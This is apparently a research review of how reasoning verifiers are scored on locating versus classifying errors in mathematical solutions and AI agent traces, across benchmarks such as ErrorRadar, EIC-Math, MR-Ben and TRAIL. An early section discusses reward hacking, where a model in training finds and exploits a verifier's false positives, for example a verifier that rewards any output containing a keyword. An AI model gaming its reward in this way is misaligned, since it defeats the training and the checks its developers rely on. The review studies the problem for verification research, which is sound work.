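# Step accuracy and category accuracy in evaluating reasoning verifiers: is an error easier to locate than to classify?

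## What step accuracy and category accuracy measure

A reasoning verifier is a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning is correct. Given a mathematics problem and a worked solution, it may return one verdict on the whole solution, a mark for each step, or the number of the first incorrect step. Some tasks also require it to name the kind of mistake, such as a calculation slip or a misreading of the question. One common design, the process reward model, scores every step. Another, the critic model, is a general language model that receives the problem and solution in its prompt and usually writes a critique before it answers.

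Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ERRORRADAR*, tested models and people on locating and classifying errors in faulty answers to school mathematics problems. They concluded that finding the wrong step is "inherently simpler" than naming the kind of error, and compared this to object detection in computer vision, where they say it is easier to predict where an object is than what it is. Before testing whether errors really are easier to locate than to classify, we need to ask whether scores on the two tasks are comparable at all.

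### Why a verifier's mistakes matter

The simplest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one, but this misses wrong steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to problems from a grade-school set and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of mostly Olympiad-level problems. A proof may have no final answer to compare. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that training models to write proofs therefore requires verifiers that check every step, since human experts cannot audit every attempt a model makes during training.

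In that kind of training, the verifier's judgement of each solution the model produces becomes the reward, and the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A false positive (a wrong solution that the verifier accepts) can therefore teach the model to produce more wrong solutions of the same sort. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately adds faults to a verifier to study their effects. Some runs flip the reward at random with a fixed probability. Others have a systematic fault, such as rewarding any output that contains a chosen keyword, whether or not it is correct.

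*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on this problem, concludes that the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce them. False positives that the model can exploit make its performance plateau or collapse, while random errors mostly delay learning. The synthesis rates the evidence as strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere. It also finds that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test, such as a benchmark, predicts only coarsely how training with it will go.

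Supervision is the other main use. Zheng and colleagues present error identification as part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. A human reviewer who is given the location of an error knows where to look. The category has a different use, which is clearest in teaching. A tutor who knows that step 3 is wrong can mark it, but needs to know the kind of mistake before choosing what the student should practise.

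### A five-step example

Take the following problem. A club buys 12 notebooks at $5 each. The shop takes 30% off the price and then adds $4 for delivery. Two members split the bill equally. How much does each of them pay? Someone hands in this solution:

1. Twelve notebooks at $5 each cost 12 × 5 = 60.
2. The discount is 30% of 60, which is 18.
3. The price after the discount is 60 − 18 = 52.
4. With delivery, the bill is 52 + 4 = 56.
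5. Each member pays 56 ÷ 2 = 28.

The subtraction in step 3 should give 42, so the bill should be 46 and each share 23. Step 3 is the *first-error step*, the earliest wrong step in a solution. Steps 4 and 5 are awkward to grade because their arithmetic is correct but they use a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues say they ask only about the earliest error because of this ambiguity.

An *error category* is a label, from a fixed list, for the kind of error someone made. Yan and colleagues use five: visual perception errors (misreading a diagram), calculation errors, reasoning errors (drawing the wrong logical connection or conclusion), knowledge errors (not knowing, or misunderstanding, a relevant fact or rule) and misinterpretation of the question. A grader using this list would label step 3 a calculation error, because the solver set up the right subtraction but forgot to borrow.

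The label would be much less obvious if step 3 had read 60 + 18 = 78. The addition is correct, but the solver should have subtracted the discount. One grader might call this a reasoning error. Another might think the solver misread "off" and call it a misinterpretation of the question. It could also count as a calculation error, because the definition that Yan and colleagues use includes mistakes in numerical signs. Under all three labels, the error is in step 3.

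Many newer tests use the trace of an AI agent instead of a written solution. An agent works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and its *trace* is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs, in order. Agents often make mistakes and then repair them, so the first mistake may be unrelated to why a run failed. Some benchmarks therefore use the *critical step*, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. If an agent wrote 52 at step 3 and corrected it to 42 at step 4, step 3 would still be its first-error step but not a critical step.

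### The three scores

Suppose a test contains $N$ faulty solutions. For solution $i$, let $s_i$ be the step that the annotators marked as the first error and $c_i$ the category they assigned. Let $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ be the verifier's answers. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

*Step accuracy* is the share of cases in which the predicted error step is exactly the annotated one:

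$$\text{Step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_i = s_i)$$

*Category accuracy* is the share in which the predicted category is the annotated one:

$$\text{Category accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\hat{c}_i = c_i)$$

*Joint accuracy* is the share in which both are right:

$$\text{Joint accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_i = s_i \text{ and } \hat{c}_i = c_i)$$

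For a trace, the annotated critical step replaces the first-error step. Three hypothetical verifiers would score as follows on the notebook solution.

| Verifier | Answer | Step | Category | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3, reasoning error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Step 5, calculation error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Step 3, calculation error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Verifier B's point for the category is questionable because step 5, 56 ÷ 2 = 28, contains no calculation error. Category accuracy only compares labels, so B gets credit for the right label even though the mistake it reports does not exist. Step accuracy gives no partial credit, so an answer of step 4 would score zero, the same as an answer of step 1, although step 4 is where the wrong number first affects the solution.

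Now imagine that the three answers came from a single verifier working on three different problems. Its step accuracy would be 2/3, its category accuracy 2/3 and its joint accuracy only 1/3. Another verifier could get both parts right on two problems and both wrong on the last. It would have the same step and category accuracy, with a joint accuracy of 2/3. So the two separate scores do not determine the joint one. Writing $S$, $C$ and $J$ for step, category and joint accuracy, they only confine it to a range:

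$$\max(0,\ S + C - 1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(S,\ C)$$

Dividing $J$ by $S$ gives the share of correctly located errors that the verifier also classified correctly. This ratio is 1/2 for the verifier whose correct locations and classifications only partly overlapped, and 1 for the one whose successes coincided. It is probably more informative than category accuracy alone about whether a verifier understands the errors it finds.

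Raw scores also depend on how easy the answers are to guess. Suppose that 60 of 100 faulty solutions contain calculation errors and the other four categories have 10 each. A verifier that always answers "calculation" has a category accuracy of 60%. This is the *majority baseline*, the score obtained by always answering with the most common category. A *chance-corrected score*, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), is the fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a verifier closes, so a verifier with 70% accuracy here has a corrected score of 0.25. A *macro-average* is the mean of the per-category scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The verifier that always answers "calculation" has a macro-averaged accuracy of 20%, because it gets every calculation error right and all the others wrong.

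### Detection, classification and breakdowns by category

Researchers who study verifiers use phrases like "error detection" for several different measurements, and confusing these measurements can lead to wrong claims about whether errors are easier to locate than to classify.

One of these is deciding whether a solution contains any error at all. Step accuracy as defined above takes the error for granted, because every solution in the sum is faulty. ProcessBench does not. Its 3,400 test cases include fully correct solutions, and the verifier must return either the index of the earliest wrong step or −1 for "no error". Counting starts from zero, so the notebook solution would carry the label 2, and a corrected copy of it would carry −1. Zheng and colleagues compute the accuracy on faulty solutions, $a$, and the accuracy on correct ones, $b$, and combine them as a harmonic mean, which they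 call F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

A verifier that finds the right step in 60% of faulty solutions and passes 90% of correct ones gets 0.72. One that passes every solution gets zero, since $a$ is zero. Only $a$ corresponds to step accuracy, though the verifier can also wrongly answer that a faulty solution has no error. The measure was still in use in 2026, when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported it for a process reward model, taking the first step with a score under 0.5 as the predicted error.

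ProcessBench contains no category labels. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to watch for four broad kinds of error (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness) but did not require them to record which kind they found, because they considered categorising errors intractable.

Hard2Verify also omits error categories, and it separates three tasks that other tests combine. It contains 200 solutions by strong models to recent, mostly open-ended competition problems, with human labels on 1,860 steps. In the first task, the verifier marks each step right or wrong. The second scores only whether the verifier and the annotators agree that the solution as a whole contains an error. In the third, the verifier names the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues grade strictly, also counting a step as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake.

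Under those rules, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the notebook solution are all wrong. A verifier that marks only step 5 as wrong would get partial credit for labelling each step, since it matches three of the five labels. It would get full credit for detecting whether the solution contains an error and no credit for locating the first error. None of these tasks involves classifying errors.

A verifier predicts an error's category only if its output includes a label from the list. This is easy to confuse with reporting step scores separately for each kind of error. If a verifier finds 80% of calculation errors and 50% of reasoning errors, the breakdown shows which errors it tends to miss, but not whether it can tell the two kinds apart. A verifier that outputs only step numbers could produce the same figures.

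PRMBench is the benchmark where step accuracy is easiest to confuse with category accuracy. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, rewrite correct solutions to contain a specified type of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories, one of which contains only alternative correct solutions. The researchers know the type of every planted error because they specified it, but the verifier never has to name it. The verifier gives each step one score for validity and another for redundancy, and a threshold turns these into yes-or-no predictions.

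Song and colleagues then report the results under each of the nine headings. In their comparison with earlier benchmarks, they list "error type detection" as a feature of PRMBench, by which they mean detecting errors of various types rather than classifying them. The closest the verifier comes to classification is in the separate redundancy score, which distinguishes a needless step from an incorrect one. The headline figures are also not step accuracies in the sense used here, because they combine F1 scores over all the steps of a solution and don't treat the first wrong step differently from the others. PRMBench-V likewise labels errors by type but requires the verifier only to find them.

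A high score on either benchmark for an error category such as contradictions between steps is therefore evidence about how well a verifier finds errors. Comparing locating with classifying requires a test that annotates each error's location and category and has the verifier predict both.

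## Tests on written mathematical solutions

ErrorRadar, Yan and colleagues' benchmark, meets that requirement. Each of its 2,500 problems comes with a faulty solution, labeled with the number of the first incorrect step and one of five error categories, and a model has to predict both labels. The strongest model and the human experts located errors more accurately than they classified them, but more than half of the models did the opposite. We therefore need to look at how the test works before drawing strong conclusions from either result.

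### How ErrorRadar works

The problems come from the question bank of an educational organisation and cover school mathematics at all ages. Every problem includes a picture, and 62% are about plane geometry. For each one, Yan and colleagues took the wrong answer that students had given most often. Annotators with a background in education, rather than the students, wrote a chain of steps leading to that answer. They also marked the step with the first error and assigned the error a category. The chains have 7.6 steps on average.

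The faulty chains in ErrorRadar are probably tidier than students' own working, because anyone who writes a chain to explain a wrong answer must first decide what went wrong. A student's working might have gaps or contain two mistakes at once. Tidier chains should make the error easier to find and may also make it easier to classify.

Models answered two separate prompts, both containing the problem, its picture, the correct answer, the student's wrong answer and the steps. For one prompt, they had to return the number of the first wrong step. For the other, they had to return one of five categories, which the prompt defined. The instructions ruled out any other text, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

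Having the correct answer probably helps a model more with locating an error than with classifying it. In the version of the notebook problem where step 3 reads 60 + 18 = 78, a model that knows each member should pay 23 can work backwards to find that the bill should be 46 and the price before delivery 42. The student has 78 at that point and nothing before it is wrong, so the error is in step 3. But the correct answer does not help the model choose among the three categories that could fit this step.

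Because the prompts are separate, a model could also point to step 3 in one response and classify an imagined mistake in step 5 in the other. Yan and colleagues do not report how often a model got both the step and the category right, which would have exposed this. For GPT-4o, the best model, the two separate scores are consistent with a joint accuracy anywhere from 8% to 53%.

### The raw scores

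The table gives step and category accuracy for the best models, two families of open models in several sizes, and the human experts. All the models accept images as well as text.

| Model | Parameters | Step accuracy (%) | Category accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 2 billion | 9.8 | 25.1 |
| InternVL2 | 8 billion | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| InternVL2 | 26 billion | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| InternVL2 | 76 billion | 54.4 | 49.5 |
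| LLaVA | 7 billion | 30.3 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA | 13 billion | 36.9 | 47.8 |
| LLaVA | 72 billion | 51.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | undisclosed | 48.7 | 52.9 |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | undisclosed | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Human experts | – | 69.8 | 60.7 |

Yan and colleagues think finding the step is easier because it involves "localizing a specific point of failure", while naming the category takes more complex reasoning and an understanding of the context in which the mistake occurred. They offer this as the likely reason for the gap but did not test it experimentally.

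Neither task was easy for the models. GPT-4o solved 82% of the problems on its own but found the error in only 55% of the faulty solutions, even with the correct answer in the prompt.

GPT-4o's two scores are only 2 points apart. With 2,500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so this gap is weak evidence that one task is easier than the other. The human gap of 9.1 points is stronger evidence, although it comes from only three experts.

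The gap between the experts' step accuracy and category accuracy also depends heavily on one category. The experts classified 75.9% of the calculation errors correctly but only 47.6% of the reasoning errors, which are the most common kind. GPT-4o classified 64.9% of the reasoning errors correctly. If the experts had done as well on reasoning errors as on calculation errors, their category accuracy would have been about 71%, slightly above their step accuracy. So the human result may reflect the difficulty of recognising what these annotators called a reasoning error more than the difficulty of classifying errors in general. The annotators sometimes disagreed about the boundaries between categories.

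### The order depends on the model

In their introduction, Yan and colleagues say that both models and humans locate errors better than they classify them. When discussing their results, they limit this claim to models with strong overall performance. The limit is needed because 12 of the 21 models in their main results have a higher category accuracy than step accuracy.

Models with a higher average of the two scores tended to do better on steps than on categories. Six of the top eight by average did better on steps, the exceptions being Qwen-VL-Max and the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2. Ten of the other 13 did better on categories.

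Comparisons between different sizes of the same model seem to support the view that classifying an error is harder than locating it. InternVL2's step accuracy rises with every increase in size, from 9.8% to 54.4%, while its category accuracy climbs to 51.2% and then dips to 49.5% at the largest size. LLaVA's category accuracy also dips at its largest size, from 47.8% to 45.0%. Yan and colleagues presume that classification is the more challenging task and that making a model larger without further training is therefore not enough to keep improving category accuracy.

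These dips may not deserve much weight, because the language model changes along with the size. The 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 uses InternLM-2, while the 76-billion-parameter version uses Hermes-2 Theta. LLaVA switches from Vicuna to Qwen1.5 at its largest size. A different language model could easily favour different labels. The dips are also small, at 1.7 and 2.8 points.

Many of the weaker models did better on categories because they called almost everything a calculation error. Calculation errors make up 36.5% of the cases, reasoning errors 38.0%, visual perception errors 15.8%, misinterpretations 4.9% and knowledge errors 4.8%. Always answering "calculation" therefore scores 36.5%, just below the majority baseline of 38.0%.

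MiniCPM-LLaMA3-V2.5, for example, classified every calculation error correctly and every misinterpretation incorrectly, and its category accuracy equalled the majority baseline. DeepSeek-VL correctly classified 90.9% of calculation errors but only 0.4% of reasoning errors. Its category accuracy of 35.7% was far above its step accuracy of 16.2%, but this is almost no evidence that it can recognise kinds of error.

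A model can also improve its step accuracy by guessing. Visual errors typically occur about halfway through a solution, but the median position for each of the other four kinds is 70% to 90% of the way through. A model that always picked a late step would beat one that picked steps at random. A fair comparison of step accuracy and category accuracy has to correct both for guessing.

### Where the categories get confused

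A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each label to cases of each true category. Yan and colleagues publish one for GPT-4o and one for the largest InternVL2 model. The numbers of correct classifications below come from these matrices and the scores for each category.

| True category | Cases | InternVL2 correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 912 | 843 | 460 |
| Reasoning | 951 | 239 | 617 |
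| Visual perception | 395 | 132 | 183 |
| Misinterpretation | 123 | 10 | 57 |
| Knowledge | 119 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 2,500 | 1,237 | 1,328 |

InternVL2 labelled 626 of the 951 reasoning errors and 244 of the 395 visual errors as calculation errors. Fewer than half of the cases it labelled "calculation" were calculation errors. GPT-4o tended to make the opposite mistake, labelling 299 calculation errors as reasoning errors.

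InternVL2 and GPT-4o score almost the same on the two large categories, calculation and reasoning errors, combined. InternVL2 classified 383 more calculation errors correctly, and GPT-4o classified 378 more reasoning errors correctly. GPT-4o's overall lead of 91 cases comes from visual errors and misinterpretations. A large part of the category score therefore depends on where a model draws the line between calculation and reasoning, and two models can draw it in very different places and still get similar totals.

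Of the visual errors it misclassified, GPT-4o labelled 48% as reasoning errors and 30% as misinterpretations. A student who misreads a diagram will also draw a wrong conclusion from it, and Yan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the model attributes the error to this later reasoning instead of the misreading. The model could do this even after finding the right step, in which case it would be scored correct on the step and wrong on the category.

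### Helping the model read the picture

If difficulty reading diagrams holds models back, better descriptions of the diagrams should raise step accuracy, category accuracy or both. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MATHAGENT* with a three-stage system. The first stage checks whether the picture and the text contain the same information. If they do not, the second stage converts the picture into text, using a formal language for plane geometry or LaTeX for tables and charts. In the third stage, a general model receives all of this and returns the step where the error occurs and the error's category.

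The test set again had 2,500 problems, and most of the baseline scores match those in ErrorRadar. With MathAgent, step accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points across six models, and category accuracy by 3.2. GPT-4o went from 55.1% to 59.5% on steps and from 53.1% to 55.1% on categories. Qwen-VL-Max gained 8.0 points on steps and 2.9 on categories. It had been more accurate at classifying errors than at locating them, but became slightly more accurate at locating them.

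Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to better extraction of information, which they say helps especially with locating errors, while classification remains difficult. This explanation fits the averages, but two of the six models, InternVL2 and LLaVA, gained more in category accuracy than in step accuracy. These are the open models that had relied heavily on the calculation label. Their accuracy on reasoning errors rose by 11.7 and 13.1 points, while their accuracy on calculation errors fell. For GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the model listed as Gemini-Pro-1.5, accuracy on reasoning errors fell by 1 to 2 points. MathAgent's effect seems to come partly from changing the models' bias toward certain labels.

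In the MathAgent results, Gemini-Pro-1.5 without MathAgent has the same scores as GPT-4o-mini in ErrorRadar, so one of the two papers has probably mislabelled a model. The human scores in MathAgent are 81.6% for steps and 72.2% for categories, each about 12 points higher than in ErrorRadar. Whatever the reason, humans locate errors more accurately than they classify them in both papers, and by almost the same margin (9.4 points in MathAgent).

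### Planted errors of nine types

The uneven categories in ErrorRadar make its category scores hard to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that each contained one error of a specified type in a single step. Their dataset, EIC-Math, has 1,800 cases. Half use problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and half use harder problems from MathQA. Three people checked a random sample of 180 cases and found that 92.5% met the specification.

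There are nine types, with 200 cases each:

- calculation errors
- counting errors
- context value errors, where a number does not match the problem
- hallucinations, meaning invented statements that contradict the question
- unit conversion errors
- operator errors, such as adding instead of subtracting
- formula confusion errors
- missing steps
- contradictory steps

With equal numbers of each type, the majority baseline is only 11%. The problems contain no pictures.

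The test is less clean than ErrorRadar in one respect, because a model must say whether the solution contains an error before it gives the step or the type. A model that wrongly accepts a solution therefore fails both tasks without attempting either. The table gives the scores on GSM8K and the share of solutions in which each model reported an error.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Type accuracy (%) | Reported an error, step prompt (%) | Reported an error, type prompt (%) |
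|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| GLM-4 | 64.0 | 34.9 | 81.9 | 94.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 35.9 | 9.0 | 54.1 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18.4 | 4.8 | 91.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 84.3 |

Four of the six models had higher step accuracy than category accuracy, and the gap was very large for GPT-4. On MathQA, GPT-4's gap was smaller but still clear, with 71.4% step accuracy and 48.1% category accuracy.

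LLaMA-2-13B is a poor counterexample because its low step accuracy comes almost entirely from accepting faulty solutions. When prompted to find the step, it reported an error in only 2.7% of the solutions (about 24 out of 900) and located roughly six of those correctly. When prompted for the error type, it reported errors in 84.3% of the solutions but named the right type in only 15% of those, not much better than chance.

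GPT-3.5's reversal is harder to dismiss, because the model reported errors fairly often with both prompts. But the reversal depends on the prompt and the dataset, and a model this weak doesn't seem to do consistently better on either measure. When Li and colleagues added worked examples to the prompts, GPT-3.5's step accuracy on GSM8K rose to 19.8% and its type accuracy fell to 17.1%, restoring the usual order. When they instead kept the prompt without examples but reversed the order of the nine types, its type accuracy rose to 28.1%. On MathQA, with the original prompts, both scores were 17.3%.

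### Counting or classifying

Li and colleagues interpret their results differently from the ErrorRadar team. They describe the average accuracies for steps and types as "close" when comparing these tasks with correcting the error. They explain that locating an error also requires counting, whereas identifying its type also requires classification. On this view, both tasks require more than understanding the mistake, and neither has to be easier than the other.

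The step and type averages are further apart than "close" implies. On GSM8K, the six models averaged 36.3% for steps, 22.4% for types and 36.2% for corrections. On MathQA, they averaged 31.0% for steps and 20.8% for types. Locating errors was clearly easier than classifying them in this test, as the ErrorRadar account would predict.

The idea of separate burdens still explains why the gap between step accuracy and category accuracy varies between error types, which an inherent difference in difficulty does not. If the burden of classification depends on the labels, the gap should vary in this way. The averages below cover all six models and both sets of problems.

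| Type of error | Step accuracy (%) | Type accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3 | 31.2 |
| Hallucination | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Unit conversion | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| Operator | 38.3 | 8.2 |
| Missing step | 32.0 | 2.9 |

Models classified calculation errors more accurately than they located them, partly because they applied that label too often. Across several prompts, GPT-3.5 gave it to about a quarter of the GSM8K cases it classified, although calculation errors make up only a ninth of the dataset.

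Overuse of one label also accounts for some of the failures on other types. The faulty step 60 + 18 = 78 in the notebook problem would be an operator error in EIC-Math. GPT-3.5 labeled 145 of the 392 operator errors as calculation errors and only 31 as operator errors. In many of these cases, it may well have detected that the calculation was wrong but chosen a reasonable-sounding label other than the one the dataset requires.

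Missing steps are difficult for another reason. Li and colleagues point out that a model must go through the whole solution to recognise that something essential is absent. But it can locate the error just by noticing that a result does not follow from the previous line, without realising that the solver left something out.

The gap between step accuracy and category accuracy also varies widely between the two benchmarks, mostly because of the step scores. On ErrorRadar, GPT-4o had a step accuracy of 55.1% and a category accuracy of 53.1%, a gap of 2 points. On the GSM8K half of EIC-Math, GPT-4 scored 84.3% and 51.6%, a gap of about 33 points. The comparison is rough because the models are different and the benchmarks differ in many ways, but it suggests that errors are much easier to locate when a single error is planted in a short, otherwise correct solution without a picture. The gap is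 therefore hard to treat as a fixed property of the two tasks.

### Explaining the error in free text

A model can also be asked to explain a mistake in its own words instead of choosing from a preset list of categories. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *MR-GSM8K*, using about 3,000 solutions to problems based on GSM8K, of which 1,571 were faulty. A small mathematical model, MetaMath-7B, wrote the solutions, so the errors were not planted. The model under test had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if it was not, identify the first step with an error and explain what was wrong. Annotators wrote their own explanations for comparison.

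The scoring method guarantees that every model scores at least as high on the step as on the reason, so these scores don't test whether locating an error is easier. Zeng and colleagues examined an explanation only when the model had already identified the right step, then divided the number of correct explanations by the number of all faulty solutions. The reason score is therefore a joint accuracy, with an explanation in place of a category.

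The later benchmark MR-Ben (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the same rule. It contains 5,975 questions with model-written solutions, 918 of them in mathematics and the rest in the sciences, medicine, logic and coding. Zeng, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores fall from one task to the next because success on each depends on success on the one before. We cannot tell from either benchmark whether locating an error is easier than explaining it.

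In these tests, the ratio of joint accuracy to step accuracy measures how often a model that finds an error can also explain it. The ratio varies widely between models on MR-GSM8K.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Step and reason correct (%) | Share of located errors explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48.8 | 46.3 | 95 |
| Llama3-70B | 38.9 | 32.7 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.6 | 20.3 | 66 |
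| Phi3-3.8B | 32.9 | 18.0 | 55 |
| Llama3-8B | 29.1 | 15.0 | 52 |

The two smallest models often found the step with the error but could not explain the error. They may have found some of these steps by guessing. GPT-4-Turbo could nearly always explain the errors it found.

This contrasts with EIC-Math, for which Li and colleagues used an early version of the same model. On GSM8K, the model had a step accuracy of 84.3% and a type accuracy of 51.6%, so it gave the right type for at most 61% of the errors it located. In MR-GSM8K, where the model only had to explain errors rather than classify them, it correctly explained 95% of the errors it located.

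I think this is the most informative comparison among these tests, but it has weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo located a much smaller share of the errors in MR-GSM8K, and the ones it did find may have been those it could best explain. A grader may also accept a vague explanation, whereas a label is either right or wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in classifying errors comes from fitting them to a list of labels. An explanation such as "the discount should have been subtracted" would be correct whether the annotator called the mistake a reasoning error or an operator error.

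MR-Ben's grading of explanations seems reasonably reliable. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's explanation with those of the annotators, and Zeng and colleagues agreed with 92 of the 100 verdicts they checked by hand.

They also tested models that were told in advance that a solution was faulty, as in ErrorRadar, using 100 faulty solutions from each subject. Llama3-70B's step accuracy rose from 14.5% to 34.6%, and the share of cases in which it got both the step and the reason right rose from 9.1% to 25.7%. GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed, from 40.9% to 41.6% on steps and from 37.9% to 38.0% on the second measure. A middling model can evidently lose many points on both tasks by failing to notice that there is an error, as LLaMA-2-13B did in EIC-Math.

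### The age of the models

Nearly all of these scores belong to models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what current models can do. Scores rose quickly even within that period. On MR-Ben's overall score, which combines judging the solution, finding the step and explaining the error, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.9 and GPT-4-Turbo scored 43.2. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a score of 55.6 on the equivalent measure in MR-GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo had scored 50.5.

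These combined scores do not separate finding an error from explaining it, so they cannot show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The older results give some reason to expect a change. In ErrorRadar, which of the two tasks was harder depended on the strength of the model, and in EIC-Math the strongest model had the largest gap in percentage points. If newer models locate nearly every error, their step accuracy can rise little further, and the gap will depend mainly on how often their labels match the annotators'.

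## Tests on the records of AI agents

Agent traces leave far more room for mistakes in locating an error than written mathematics solutions do. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, in *LongRCA Bench*. They tested five models with six ways of searching the trace on a sample of 200 runs, and the best combination picked the right step 31.5% of the time.

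The number of steps is the most obvious difference from the mathematics tests. ErrorRadar's solutions average 7.6 steps, while an agent's trace can have over a hundred. The list of error categories doesn't grow with the trace, so we might expect locating an error to lose its advantage over classifying it as traces get longer.

Traces also tend to contain several errors. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks. In one run, the web-browsing agent failed ten times to find the information it needed, and the annotators put all ten failures in the same category. If one of these were the critical step, a judge that picked another would get the step wrong but the category right.

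A failure may also become visible long after its cause. In one LongRCA run, a travel-planning system recorded nightly hotel prices as if each covered a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but left the hotel total wrong. The annotators placed the error at step 73, where the system first recorded the prices. A judge that detected only the wrong total in the final plan would have to trace it back to that step.

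### Several errors in one trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the judge has to list every error in a trace. Its 148 traces come from agents working on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects. Each trace consists of spans, each of which records a single activity, such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans and labelled them using more than 20 categories. The judge reads the whole trace in one prompt and returns the span and category of each error it finds.

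On the GAIA part, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.546 for location, 0.389 for category and 0.183 for getting both right. GPT-4.1 scored higher for category (0.218) than for location (0.107). Five of the eight models did better on category than on location, and so did many of the weaker models in ErrorRadar.

The location and category scores are hard to compare because they use different formulas. Deshpande and colleagues give no formula for location accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), which follows TRAIL's reporting protocol, defines it as the share of the judge's reported spans that match a span marked by the annotators. This is more lenient than step accuracy, since a judge could get full marks by reporting one correct span per trace and missing every other error. The category score is a weighted F1, which also penalises missed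 errors.

A random guess would often succeed under this definition of location accuracy. In the GAIA part, 383 of the 977 spans contain an error, so picking spans at random would score about 0.39. In the SWE-bench part, 192 of the 1,010 spans contain one, so random picking would score about 0.19. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 beat random guessing on GAIA, and Gemini's score is about a quarter of the way from 0.39 to a perfect 1.

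GPT-4.1's location score is far below chance on GAIA and exactly zero on SWE-bench. A model that misjudged the spans should still have located some errors by luck. GPT-4.1 may have returned identifiers that match no span, because each identifier is a string of 16 random-looking characters that the model must copy from a very long input. The average SWE-bench trace contains over 600,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Alternatively, the original scoring may also penalise missed errors. Either way, a low location score on TRAIL is weak evidence that the model did not know where the error was.

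Later work on TRAIL split the reading of the trace into smaller tasks. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, used a system that plans which spans to examine and then analyses them, with a memory of earlier traces. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 evaluate each span separately, with some checks on the whole trace. Their system then translated the results into TRAIL's categories. Both teams tested their own companies' systems. The table compares these systems with models that read the whole trace at once.

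| Judge | GAIA location | GAIA category F1 | GAIA joint | SWE-bench location | SWE-bench category F1 | SWE-bench joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.107 | 0.218 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.166 | 0.000 |
| o3 | 0.535 | 0.296 | 0.092 | too long | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.148 | 0.050 |
| AgentCompass | 0.657 | 0.309 | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.051 |
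| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.410 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.259 | 0.238 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.330 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.292 | 0.434 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.504 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 0.823 | 0.547 | 0.616 | 0.860 | 0.698 | 0.638 |

The scores for the three 2026 models reading whole traces exclude traces that exceeded their input limits. The excluded traces make up 6% to 9% of the GAIA part and 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench part.

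GPT-5.4 appears to classify errors better when it reads the whole trace, but to locate them better when it reads one span at a time. With single spans, it does not have to search for the error or copy an identifier, because each judgement already belongs to a known span. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method rather than the model's ability. This seems at least partly right, since their location scores are well above chance, but the formula does not show how many errors their system missed.

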